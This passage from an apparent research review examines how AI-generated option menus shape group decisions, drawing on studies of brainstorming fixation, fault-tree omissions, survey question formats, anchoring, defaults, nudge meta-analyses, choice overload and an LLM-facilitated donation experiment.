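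People can also converge without seeing one another's ideas if they consult the same source. Dolan (2025), in *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate*, reports an experiment by Oppenheimer and Patterson in which 256 undergraduates had three minutes to list unusual uses for an umbrella or a shield, with or without Google. Google returned many suggestions for umbrellas and only a couple for shields. Individuals with Google listed more uses for an umbrella than those without it, and about as many for a shield.

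The researchers then pooled the answers into nominal groups. Among the larger groups, those without Google had more distinct ideas than those with it, even for umbrellas, because Google users listed many of the same uses, often in the same order. When the researchers reanalysed data from an earlier study by Oliva and Storm, all 20 comparisons favoured the groups without Google. The students never met as a group, and the task was short and artificial. Still, the result suggests that when members of a group each consult the same assistant before a meeting, they may each bring a longer list than usual but have fewer distinct ideas to discuss as a group.

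### When examples widen the search

Other people's ideas can also help. In a model by Nijstad and colleagues, summarised by Del Missier and colleagues, a person coming up with ideas recalls a cluster of related knowledge and follows associations within it. When these run out, the person has to make a deliberate effort to find a cue that leads to a different cluster. An outside example can supply that cue. A member who has run out of ideas about leisure might read "guest room", think of visiting relatives, and then of a room for visiting nurses.

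On this account, the variety of the examples matters a great deal. Nijstad and colleagues found that varied examples widened the range of ideas people then produced. This is consistent with Kohn and Smith's results, because their confederates posted typical ideas from the most popular categories. Those examples gave participants more reason to stay in the categories where they would probably have started anyway.

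*Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of research, also finds evidence for both interference and stimulation. It identifies turn-taking as the major reason groups produce fewer ideas than people working separately. Without that obstacle, exposure to other people's ideas could in principle improve the number and quality of ideas. The review adds that exploring a category in depth tends to produce more original ideas. Covering fewer categories is therefore not always a loss. If the cooperative had already agreed on a leisure room, a menu that kept everyone thinking about leisure might help.

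*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result for AI suggestions. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries read example uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe, and then submitted one idea of their own. The examples included no AI ideas, a few or many. The AI ideas came from GPT-3.5, then the free model behind ChatGPT. The human ideas came from earlier participants in the same condition, so each person's idea could influence later participants.

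Ashkinaze and colleagues found that when the sets contained many AI ideas, participants' own ideas differed more from one another, and this diversity grew faster as the experiment went on. Sets with only a few AI ideas had no such effect. In either case, individual ideas scored no higher on an automated measure of originality.

Everyone in the experiment saw examples, so the result does not contradict the findings on fixation. Participants in the condition without AI read other people's ideas, which is what narrowed the range in Kohn and Smith's groups. Many AI examples left people's ideas more diverse than human examples did, but the experiment did not compare either with seeing no examples. One plausible reason for the difference is that ideas in the all-human condition kept circulating among the participants, while the AI examples came from outside.

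Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment also measured something different from the others. Each participant submitted only one idea per object, so the study can't show whether the examples stopped anyone from thinking of a second or third. It measured diversity by comparing strangers' ideas, which is closer to diversity across groups than within one. Participants also did not write the prompts, so they could not add to the convergence by typing similar ones, as ChatGPT users probably did in the earlier experiments.

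When the AI ideas were labeled as such, participants were more likely to adopt them for the more difficult objects. The experiment used only five objects, and Ashkinaze and colleagues call this finding speculative. If it holds more generally, group members would rely on a menu most when they found it hardest to think of options themselves.

How people use examples also depends on their instructions. George and Wiley, in *Need something different*, gave participants a list of common uses for an object and warned them to avoid those uses, which made their ideas more original. The cooperative could likewise treat its menu as a list of obvious answers for members to try to go beyond. But groups often don't want originality, and the obvious use for a spare room may well be the right one.

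These differences explain much of the apparent conflict. Examples seem most likely to narrow people's ideas when they are typical and come from a few categories, and when the alternative is thinking alone. They are more likely to widen the range when they come from categories people would not have reached, or when they replace more repetitive examples. A four-item menu from an assistant is probably more likely to narrow ideas than widen them, since models tend to propose typical options. No experiment described here tested that directly by varying the contents of an AI menu in a group with a real decision to make.

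### AI contributors in human groups

Two small experiments compared brainstorming groups that had an AI contributor with groups that had none. *When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (La Scala, Berney and colleagues, 2025), the larger of the two, studied 96 students in 23 groups on a course at a Swiss university. Each group had 15 minutes to suggest ideas for a digital product that addressed a social or environmental problem of its choice. Students posted their ideas anonymously on a shared board. In half of the conditions, GPT-4o also posted ideas, which the software marked as AI-generated.

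The groups also differed in when students saw one another's ideas. In live groups, each idea appeared immediately, and the AI added one for every three from the students. In the other groups, students wrote in rounds and saw earlier ideas only when a new round began. In these groups, the AI added two ideas per round.

In the live groups, students with the AI produced fewer ideas each. The effect was −0.61 standard deviations, with a 94 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) from −1.22 to −0.07. There was no clear effect in the groups that worked in rounds (0.16, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.67). Students in those groups also read the AI's ideas, but they had uninterrupted time to write between readings. This pattern suggests that the AI reduced the number of ideas in the live groups more by interrupting students than by making them fixate on its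 ideas.

For originality, the estimates were −0.17 in the live groups and −0.24 in the groups that worked in rounds. Both intervals included zero, though the one for the groups that worked in rounds barely did. La Scala and colleagues conclude in their summary that exposure to AI ideas decreased both fluency (the number of ideas) and originality. The evidence for lower fluency is reasonable but limited to live groups, and the evidence for lower originality is weak.

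The AI's ideas scored higher for originality than the students', at 0.64 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the AI added one idea for every three from students, the total number of ideas would shrink only if the students' own output fell by more than a quarter. Students rated the software more highly when the AI took part, so they may not have noticed any loss.

There are several reasons for caution. The analysis treated students as independent although they worked in groups, and there were only about six groups per condition. Each condition had its own classroom, so a difference between rooms could look like an effect of the AI. Students could also talk, but the software recorded only what they wrote. They had chosen their problems days earlier, and at least one group had already brainstormed. Ideas that students already held may be harder to displace than ideas they hadn't thought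 of yet, so the effect could be larger for groups new to a problem. La Scala and colleagues instead expect their system to work better with such groups, and the experiment can't show which is right.

The other experiment was smaller, but its AI worked much more like an option menu. Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, had 24 participants brainstorm for 15 minutes at a time in Slack, a workplace chat program. They compared groups of three without AI, groups of three with AI, and individuals with AI. Any member of an AI group could ask the assistant for suggestions in the shared channel, and it replied with a list of three ideas that everyone could see, such as themed nights or a loyalty programme for a business that wanted more customers.

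Groups without AI produced 17.4 ideas on average, while groups with AI produced 8.1 of their own. Human ideas made up about 40 per cent of the AI groups' ideas, which implies a total of very roughly 20. The AI groups therefore probably had about as many ideas in total as the groups without AI, but more than half came from the assistant. Huang and colleagues' product-design teams showed a similar replacement when they had early access to AI. Two raters found no significant differences in the quality of the human ideas. The ideas within each AI group were somewhat more alike on a text-based measure (0.47 against 0.64), but with so few groups this difference was not significant either.

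Participants also reported making slightly less effort with the AI (5.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.67), though the difference fell just short of significance. Another possible cause, besides fixation and interruption, is therefore that people stop trying to think of ideas when an assistant will produce three on request. If so, a more varied menu might reduce fixation but would do little for members who had decided to leave the work to the assistant.

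The main weakness is that every group worked without AI first and with it second, so some of the fall could reflect tiredness or boredom. Kamada and colleagues varied which topic came first, but that does not remove the problem. With only eight groups, a few unusually quiet ones could also change the averages considerably.

Two later rounds compared groups with individuals when both had AI. Each person contributed fewer ideas in a group (4.3) than alone (6.6), although this difference was not quite significant. Group ideas scored higher on seven-point scales for originality (3.94 against 3.19) and for combining different perspectives (4.29 against 3.58). Working with others may therefore reduce the fixation that comes with using an assistant alone. The order was again fixed, with the group round always first.

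Neither experiment recorded what members had in mind before the AI contributed, so the missing human ideas could be ones people already had but never posted, or ones they would have thought of later in the session. For the cooperative, the first kind would include the workshop that three members already want.

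## What happens to options the list leaves out

An assistant's menu may end with a line such as "or something else entirely", which in principle covers the workshop, the laundry and every other use the menu omits. In experiments, people give a catch-all category much less weight than they give the same possibilities when a list names them. If the cooperative's members do the same, they will think the menu is more complete than it is and have less reason to look further. This differs from part-set cuing, in which a list makes other items harder to recall, because people also underrate unlisted possibilities they know well.

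### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use fault trees to analyse complex systems such as nuclear power stations, where a missing branch can lead them to underestimate a risk. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches on a simpler tree of reasons why a car might fail to start.

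The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused. Among the college students, 93 saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw "pruned" trees, which lacked three of the six named branches.

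Most of the missing causes' share went to the branches still on the page rather than to "all other problems", according to figures the same researchers give in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students with the full tree attributed 39 per cent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to other problems. If students whose tree lacked those three branches had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have put "other" at 46.8 per cent. They put it at 14 per cent, so only about a sixth of the missing share had moved there. The battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent.

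The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The table shows how much each group assigned to "other" on a pruned tree, and how much it would have assigned if the removed branches' entire share had moved there.

| Group | Branches removed | Given to "other" | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
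| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The expected figures are based on estimates by similar people who saw the full tree, not on garage records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on the list, but not which estimates are most accurate.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share to "other", well over twice the proportion students moved with the same tree. There were only 29 mechanics, 13 of whom saw the full tree, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.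 A member of the cooperative who has managed shared buildings would probably notice more of the menu's omissions than a new tenant would, but would still miss some.

A second study replicated the result and found another effect. People who saw a pruned tree, with its shorter list of causes, gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A short menu might similarly lead members to think there is little they could do with the room, though the study didn't test anything like that.

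People also attributed about 30 per cent more of the failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to a branch made little difference, since people could judge its importance accurately from a bare mention. If this holds for menus, an option must be listed to get proper consideration, but a few words are enough. Listing "guest room for relatives" and "guest room for paying visitors" separately might also make hosting look more promising than a single entry would.

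### Possibilities people already know

Mechanics presumably know that ignition systems fail, so forgetting doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) also found it among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

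Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 per cent. Those with the long list gave the possibilities covered by that option a total of 69 per cent. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one. Appendicitis is the textbook cause of pain in that place, so it is hard to believe that half the doctors had never heard of it or could not have recalled it if asked.

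Another of the experiments required almost no recall. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a heart attack patient, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute this to attention, with each physician giving too much weight to the outcome on the page and too little to the unnamed alternatives, although these were obvious.

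Tversky and Koehler had proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On this account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

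If A is a general label that covers A₁ and A₂, its support is usually less than the support the two would have if someone spelled them out:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Suppose the cooperative's members estimate how likely it is that the best use for the room is missing from the menu. There are ten possible uses, four on the menu and six known only to members, and each has a support of 1 when a list names it. If the list named all ten, the six would together get a probability of 60 per cent. If "something else" has only half their combined support, it gets 3/(4 + 3), or 43 per cent. Half is not an extreme assumption, since the Stanford doctors' averages imply slightly less and those of the students in the table's first row imply less than a fifth.

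Groups rarely estimate such probabilities aloud, but a list can also affect what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. All the students read the same facts about the patient and were told that many diagnoses were possible, but one version named only sinusitis, while the other named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. With the short list, 20 per cent recommended a scan, compared with 32 per cent with the long one. The study does not show which group made the better decision, since unnecessary scans have drawbacks too.

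### Availability, ambiguity or credibility

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why "other" gets too little weight on a pruned tree:

- **Availability:** people judge a category by how easily examples come to mind, and "all other problems" brings few to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a named branch. If someone leaves the headlights on overnight, the fault could belong under "battery" or "other".
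- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included all the important causes, so whatever is left must be minor.

The credibility explanation would make the behaviour fairly reasonable, since a doctor's list of common causes usually does include the common causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying the credibility of the story behind the tree. They also had people generate causes, to isolate availability, and sort causes into categories, to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity added to it when the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the error, even though participants had definite expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

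This result suggests that a simple disclaimer may not help much. A warning that the list was incomplete might correct people if they discounted the missing options because they trusted the list, but the students with the pruned trees had already read that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". After a similar sentence at the end of an AI menu, members would know they could suggest a workshop, but they might still not think of one. Trust could still matter more with an assistant than with a researcher's diagram, because an assistant answers the group's own question and can seem knowledgeable about it, but Russo and Kolzow's experiment can't settle whether it does.

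A group could also mistake an ambiguous proposal for an option already on the menu. If someone proposes a workshop, the chair might well treat it as a version of the "shared office" on the list. The group would then discuss desks and quiet hours, and the member who wanted a space for woodworking might not get another chance to explain.

If availability is the main cause, people should do better when they think of some missing possibilities themselves. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found this in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Hospitality managers made the same error as the students and mechanics, but the error shrank when they thought of further causes.

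However, more effort does not always help. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who generated more reasons gave "other" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. Those who had to generate more found the task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other reasons existed. In later experiments in the series, this happened with people who knew relatively little about the subject. People who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled, which fits the result with managers. For a group of mixed experience, asking each member for one or two unlisted options therefore seems safer than asking for ten.

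### Closed lists in surveys

Like the cooperative's chair, survey researchers must choose between offering a fixed list of answers (a closed question) and letting people answer in their own words (an open question). In 1979, Schuman and Presser used both forms to ask people what they would most prefer in a job. The closed form offered high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. *Wiki surveys*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that nearly 60 per cent of the answers to the open question were not among those five.

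The five options are sensible, and a researcher who used only the closed form would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem, since every respondent who picked one would have given a countable answer. According to Bit by Bit, closed questions came to dominate surveys because they are easier to use, not because anyone proved that they measure opinion better. Menus appeal to groups for the same reason, since voting on four options takes much less time than sorting out 12 people's descriptions of what they want.

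An open question records what somebody mentions first, and a person who mentions friendly colleagues may care almost as much about income, so fewer than 60 per cent of people may be unhappy with everything on the list. The experiment also does not show which question is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that opinions have no external record to check an answer against. Researchers can give comparable groups different forms of a question and compare the answers, but a difference usually does not show which form was right.

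Schuman and Scott ran a harsher test in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and only 2.4 per cent named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When a closed question listed those four problems, 60 per cent chose one of them, even though the question explicitly invited people to name a different one. This comes closer to an AI menu than a pruned fault tree does, because people were choosing what mattered to them and could freely add their own answer.

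According to the same paper, open questions can mislead too. When people were asked to name the most important national or world event or change of the previous half century, just over 1 per cent mentioned the invention of the computer. About 30 per cent chose it when it appeared on a list. Many people had probably taken the open question to be about wars and politics, so they did not think of inventions. An open discussion in the cooperative could be limited in the same way if everyone assumed that the room had to be for residents, and a menu that included an outside tenant would remove that limit.

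Lists are also used as memory aids. Kalton and Schuman describe media surveys that show people a list of newspapers and ask which they have read. People report more reading when shown the list, though some of the increase may come from misdating what they read earlier. In *Risk*, a guide to controversies over hazards, Fischhoff recommends checklists to journalists and scientists because they help people use what they know and acknowledge what they have left out. That advice depends on the checklist being thorough, which a quick list of four suggestions seldom is.

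### New York's open list

Salganik and Levy designed the wiki survey to combine the two kinds of question. It begins with a list of ideas, but respondents can add their own for later respondents to consider. In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used a wiki survey to gather residents' views for PlaNYC 2030, the city's sustainability plan.

The office started with 25 ideas from its earlier consultations, such as requiring big buildings to become more energy efficient. The website showed each visitor two ideas at random and asked which was better for creating a greener city. Visitors could choose one, say they couldn't decide, or submit their own idea, and they could continue for as long as they liked. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas. The office added those it approved to the list. According to Bit by Bit, residents had submitted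 eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas.

Residents' eight places in the top ten do not show that their ideas did better than the office's. If the office approved all 464 ideas, residents supplied 95 per cent of the list and would have been expected to take nine or ten of the top ten places if scores were unrelated to who proposed an idea. Even if the office had approved only 100, the expected number would have been eight. Two of the office's 25 ideas reached the top ten, a much higher rate than eight out of 464. Ideas that arrived late also appeared in fewer comparisons, so their scores were less certain, and a few may have ranked highly by luck.

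The additions are still just as useful to the city. An office that wants the best ideas cares about the top of the list, not the average, and a closed survey would have excluded eight of the ten ideas that residents rated highest. But somebody had to approve the additions, and ranking them took thousands of comparisons. A cooperative with 12 members would have far fewer suggestions to handle, but also far fewer votes to tell good ones from bad.

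The design also differs from an "other" line in who sees the added answer, and this difference probably matters. If a respondent writes "better bicycle parking" beside "other" on an ordinary form, no other respondent will see it. In the wiki survey, an approved idea became a named option with the same standing as the mayor's, so later visitors did not have to think of it themselves. A group using an AI menu could do the equivalent by adding the workshop to the list before anyone compares the options.

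### Whether someone in the group speaks up

The participants in the fault-tree and medical experiments made their estimates alone, but in a group, one member can name an option the others have overlooked. Once someone says "workshop", the group can weigh that option separately instead of as part of "something else".

An unlisted idea is more likely to come up when more members hold it. Suppose each person with an unlisted idea has a 30 per cent chance of raising it after reading the menu, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the workshop's three supporters mentions it is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a music room that only one person wants. Assuming independence probably overstates the workshop's chance, since three neighbours who read the same menu may all conclude that the discussion has moved past their idea.

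The 30 per cent figure is invented, and the experiments on lists offer no good way to estimate it. They measured how people divided probabilities or answered a survey, not whether someone with a different idea would interrupt a meeting to propose it. Members may speak up more readily against an assistant's list than against a colleague's, because nobody present has to defend it. They may also speak up less if they assume that an assistant that knows so much must have considered a workshop and rejected it.

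## How listed options pull judgement: anchors, order and recommendations

Apart from merit, an option's chance of being chosen from a menu can depend on whether a number appears beside it, where it comes in the list, which heading it falls under and whether the assistant recommends it. Most of the evidence comes from individuals choosing from a fixed set that a researcher or shopkeeper had arranged. Much of it belongs to research on nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer people without removing options or changing financial incentives. Researchers disagree sharply about how much nudges achieve.

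### Numbers as anchors

Suppose the cooperative's menu reads "guest room (about $4,000)". Nobody has priced a workshop, so a member estimating its cost may start from $4,000 and adjust, probably not far enough. This is anchoring, in which a value already stated pulls later judgements towards it.

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent after the wheel showed 10 and 45 per cent after it showed 65.

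One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Another is that comparing the true value with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. People may also take the number as a hint, assuming nobody would mention it without a reason. This is sensible if the assistant's $4,000 is a decent estimate, but not if the model made it up.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. At that size, the average estimate from people who saw a high anchor is higher than about 80 per cent of estimates from people who saw a low one. The effect stayed large after a correction for extensive publication bias. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was random, when people merely happened to see it, when it measured something other than what they were estimating, or when they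 had an incentive to be accurate. So the price of a guest room is more likely to affect what members think a workshop would cost than how useful they think it would be.

Anchors seem to have a smaller effect on the prices people will pay or accept. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies of these prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments had reported.

The effect can also shrink when people know what they are judging. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, asked 12,041 researchers to rate papers they had cited. Before rating, most of them had to say whether the paper's quality was above or below a number, either its citation count or a random access code for the survey. The code had a small effect and the citation count hardly any. In an earlier survey, where respondents only typed the code in,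 it made no difference. A price that members stop to discuss may therefore influence them more than one they skim past.

Negotiations are closer to group decisions. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, a meta-analysis of simulated negotiations, found that the opening demand or offer significantly affected the final deal. But negotiators know that the other side chose its opening number to suit itself, so they have more reason to be on their guard than members of a cooperative who get a number from an assistant.

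### Position and grouping

People tend to read a list from the top, and some stop once they find something acceptable. Malthouse and colleagues cite research on shopping software in which putting the products in order concentrated shoppers' attention near the top. As an invented example, if each reader had an 80 per cent chance of going on from one option to the next, everyone would consider the first of four options, but only 51 per cent would consider the last. With four short options, fewer readers would probably stop early.

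An effect size for position on an AI menu is hard to find. The nearest figure in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* is for accessibility, meaning putting an option within easier reach. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), based on only seven observations. It also may not apply to AI menus, because reading a fourth line takes less effort than walking further along a canteen counter.

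Order may still affect a group more than it would affect separate readers. Survey researchers can vary the order between respondents so that any advantage of coming first cancels out, but the cooperative's members all read the same message. If they discuss the options in the order listed and run short of time, the gym gets only the last five minutes, even though the AI might have listed it first on another request.

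Grouping affects judgement because people tend to spread their attention or money fairly evenly over the headings they see. Two of the cooperative's four options, the playroom and the gym, are for leisure, so a member who weights every option equally gives leisure half the total. If the assistant sorts the same options under hosting, work and leisure, a member who weights every heading equally gives leisure a third.

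People don't follow such a rule strictly. In the fault-tree research, splitting a branch in two raised its share by much less than an even spread would have. The results were also individuals' estimates, not a group's preferences.

### Defaults and marked recommendations

A default is the option that takes effect unless somebody declines it. People may keep it because changing takes effort, or because they read it as advice. In a meeting, an assistant's "I'd suggest the guest room" becomes a default if the chair adds "unless anyone objects". *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the average effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations. That estimate is based on only 14 observations, and its interval runs from 0.17 (a small effect) to 1.00 (a very large one).

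Following a default can be a good decision. In a game by Callaway and colleagues, people chose among baskets of prizes and spent points to see what each contained. In some rounds the game offered, as a default, the basket with the most points before any adjustment for what each prize was worth. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reports that players earned about 161 points without this default and 175 with it, while random choice would have earned 150 and perfect play 184. The default closed about three fifths of the gap to perfect play because it drew on information that players had to spend points to see. An assistant has no such advantage over the cooperative, whose members have more information about who would use a workshop.

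Cherep and colleagues gave the same game to eight language models from 2024 and early 2025. The models were more susceptible to the nudges than people were. When a default was present, four of them averaged 179.54 points, exactly what they would have earned by accepting it every time. Newer models may behave differently, but a group that pastes a menu into a second model for an independent opinion would be wise to delete the first model's recommendation.

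An assistant can favour an option through the explanation beside it, without marking the option as recommended. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested this with 529 people choosing instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that already matched their stated preferences. Compared with explanations that left sustainability out, those that plainly disclosed sustainability information left choices essentially unchanged. The share of sustainable selections was significantly higher when the model framed the same information persuasively (69 per cent) or mentioned what other people do (67 per cent). Because the researchers had prompted the model to persuade, the experiment shows that wording can change choices but does not establish that it does so in ordinary menus.

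Telling people about a nudge may not protect them from it. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge is disclosed. If that's right, recommending the guest room would mostly sway members who half wanted one anyway, and the workshop's three supporters would be harder to shift.

### How large are the effects of nudges?

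A large 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. That average is probably too high, because journals prefer significant results and small studies reach significance only when their estimates are large.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of how studies get published. The table shows its estimates, with 95 per cent intervals for the adjusted ones. The "structure" category covers changes to how options are arranged, including defaults, and is the most like an option menu.

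| Type of nudge | Unadjusted | Adjusted for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

The adjusted data clearly favour no average effect for information nudges but are inconclusive for structure nudges, fitting an effect and no effect about equally well. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimated effect of structure nudges rose to 0.23 and the evidence weakly favoured a real effect. Their title is therefore too sweeping for structure nudges, the category that matters most here.

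*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed Mertens and colleagues' interpretation. Its adjusted average effect was close to zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Replication Index objects to both corrections, arguing that hundreds of different interventions cannot share one effect size and that an average doesn't predict what a particular nudge will do. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, goes further and argues that such averages are meaningless.

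Researchers also distort the record by adjusting their analyses until a result becomes significant, a practice called p-hacking, but this may have made the published average more accurate. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, estimate that p-hacking offset up to 54 per cent of the bias from selective publication in the nudge data. If journals publish little except significant results, many of the estimates published without p-hacking are overestimates that reached significance by chance. P-hacking a result that would have narrowly missed significance adds a smaller estimate to the record, which lowers the average. The calculation depends on assumptions about how true effects are distributed, and it still implies that the figure of 0.43 is inflated.

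A complete record of trials avoids most of this problem. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two organisations that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that these nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The 1.4-point effect was still clearly different from zero.

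The broadest estimate covers incentives and other interventions as well as nudges. Kaiser, Kloidt, Mata and Hertwig combined 269 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.173, which fell to 0.063 after adjustment, according to the abstract in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2025). The true effects varied around the adjusted average with a standard deviation of 0.129. If they are normally distributed, about one in seven exceeds 0.2 and nearly a third are below zero. It seems reasonable to expect the order and recommendations in an option menu to have small effects in most meetings and sizeable ones in a few, probably where members have no strong preference.

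### The case for a short list

A short list may also help people reach a decision. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* defines choice overload as the bad consequences of having too many options, such as putting off the decision, regretting it, or feeling less satisfied with the result. *Mate Choice Plurality, Choice Overload, and Singlehood* describes the best-known study, in which a grocery store displayed either six or 24 exotic jams for tasting. Of the customers who saw six, 30 per cent bought a jam, compared with 3 per cent of those who saw 24.

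That difference was not typical. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that larger sets of options had an average effect of virtually zero. The results varied widely, with larger sets helping in some experiments and hurting in others. The analysis found several conditions that might matter, but none sufficient to produce overload.

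Chernev and colleagues looked for such conditions in a later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, which covers 99 observations and 7,202 participants. They identified four factors that make a large set more likely to hurt:

- **Complexity of the set:** the options are hard to compare, or none is clearly best.
- **Difficulty of the task:** people are short of time, for example.
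- **Uncertain preferences:** people don't yet know what they want.
- **The goal:** people have to choose something and are not just browsing.

The cooperative meets most of these conditions. A laundry and a music room are hard to compare, some members don't know what they want, and the meeting has to end with a decision. The case for giving it a short list is therefore stronger than the average effect of zero suggests.

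Very short lists also have drawbacks. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes an experiment in which people who could pick from four or 16 mental health exercises appeared more likely to practise one, and were more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one. The smaller jam display had six items, two more than the cooperative's menu, and nine ideas are much closer to that number than to the 24 in the larger display.

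These experiments also tested individuals choosing from sets fixed by someone else. They mostly measured whether people chose and how they felt about choosing, not whether the set included the best option. So they support comparing only a few options on screen, but they give a group little reason to keep its pool of ideas small. The cooperative could write up all nine ideas and the gym, then cut the list to four before the serious discussion.

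### Dividing money with an AI facilitator

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how a model affects judgement in groups. In the study, run at Google DeepMind, 879 people in groups of three divided a real donation budget of $7,200. In each of three rounds, a group saw three charities drawn from a set of nine. Each member privately proposed a split, discussed it with the group in a five-minute text chat, and then privately gave a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

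One study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators under a minimal prompt. The other, with 675 people, included a comparison without AI. In that study, each group spent one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that followed a set of principles and stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and were told not to suggest allocations. The table gives this study's main results.

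| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0–100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Share for Global Fund for Women, against no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
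| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they had little room to, because the median group without a facilitator already finished at 100. A group with a real conflict of interest might have gained more from a facilitator, or been easier to influence.

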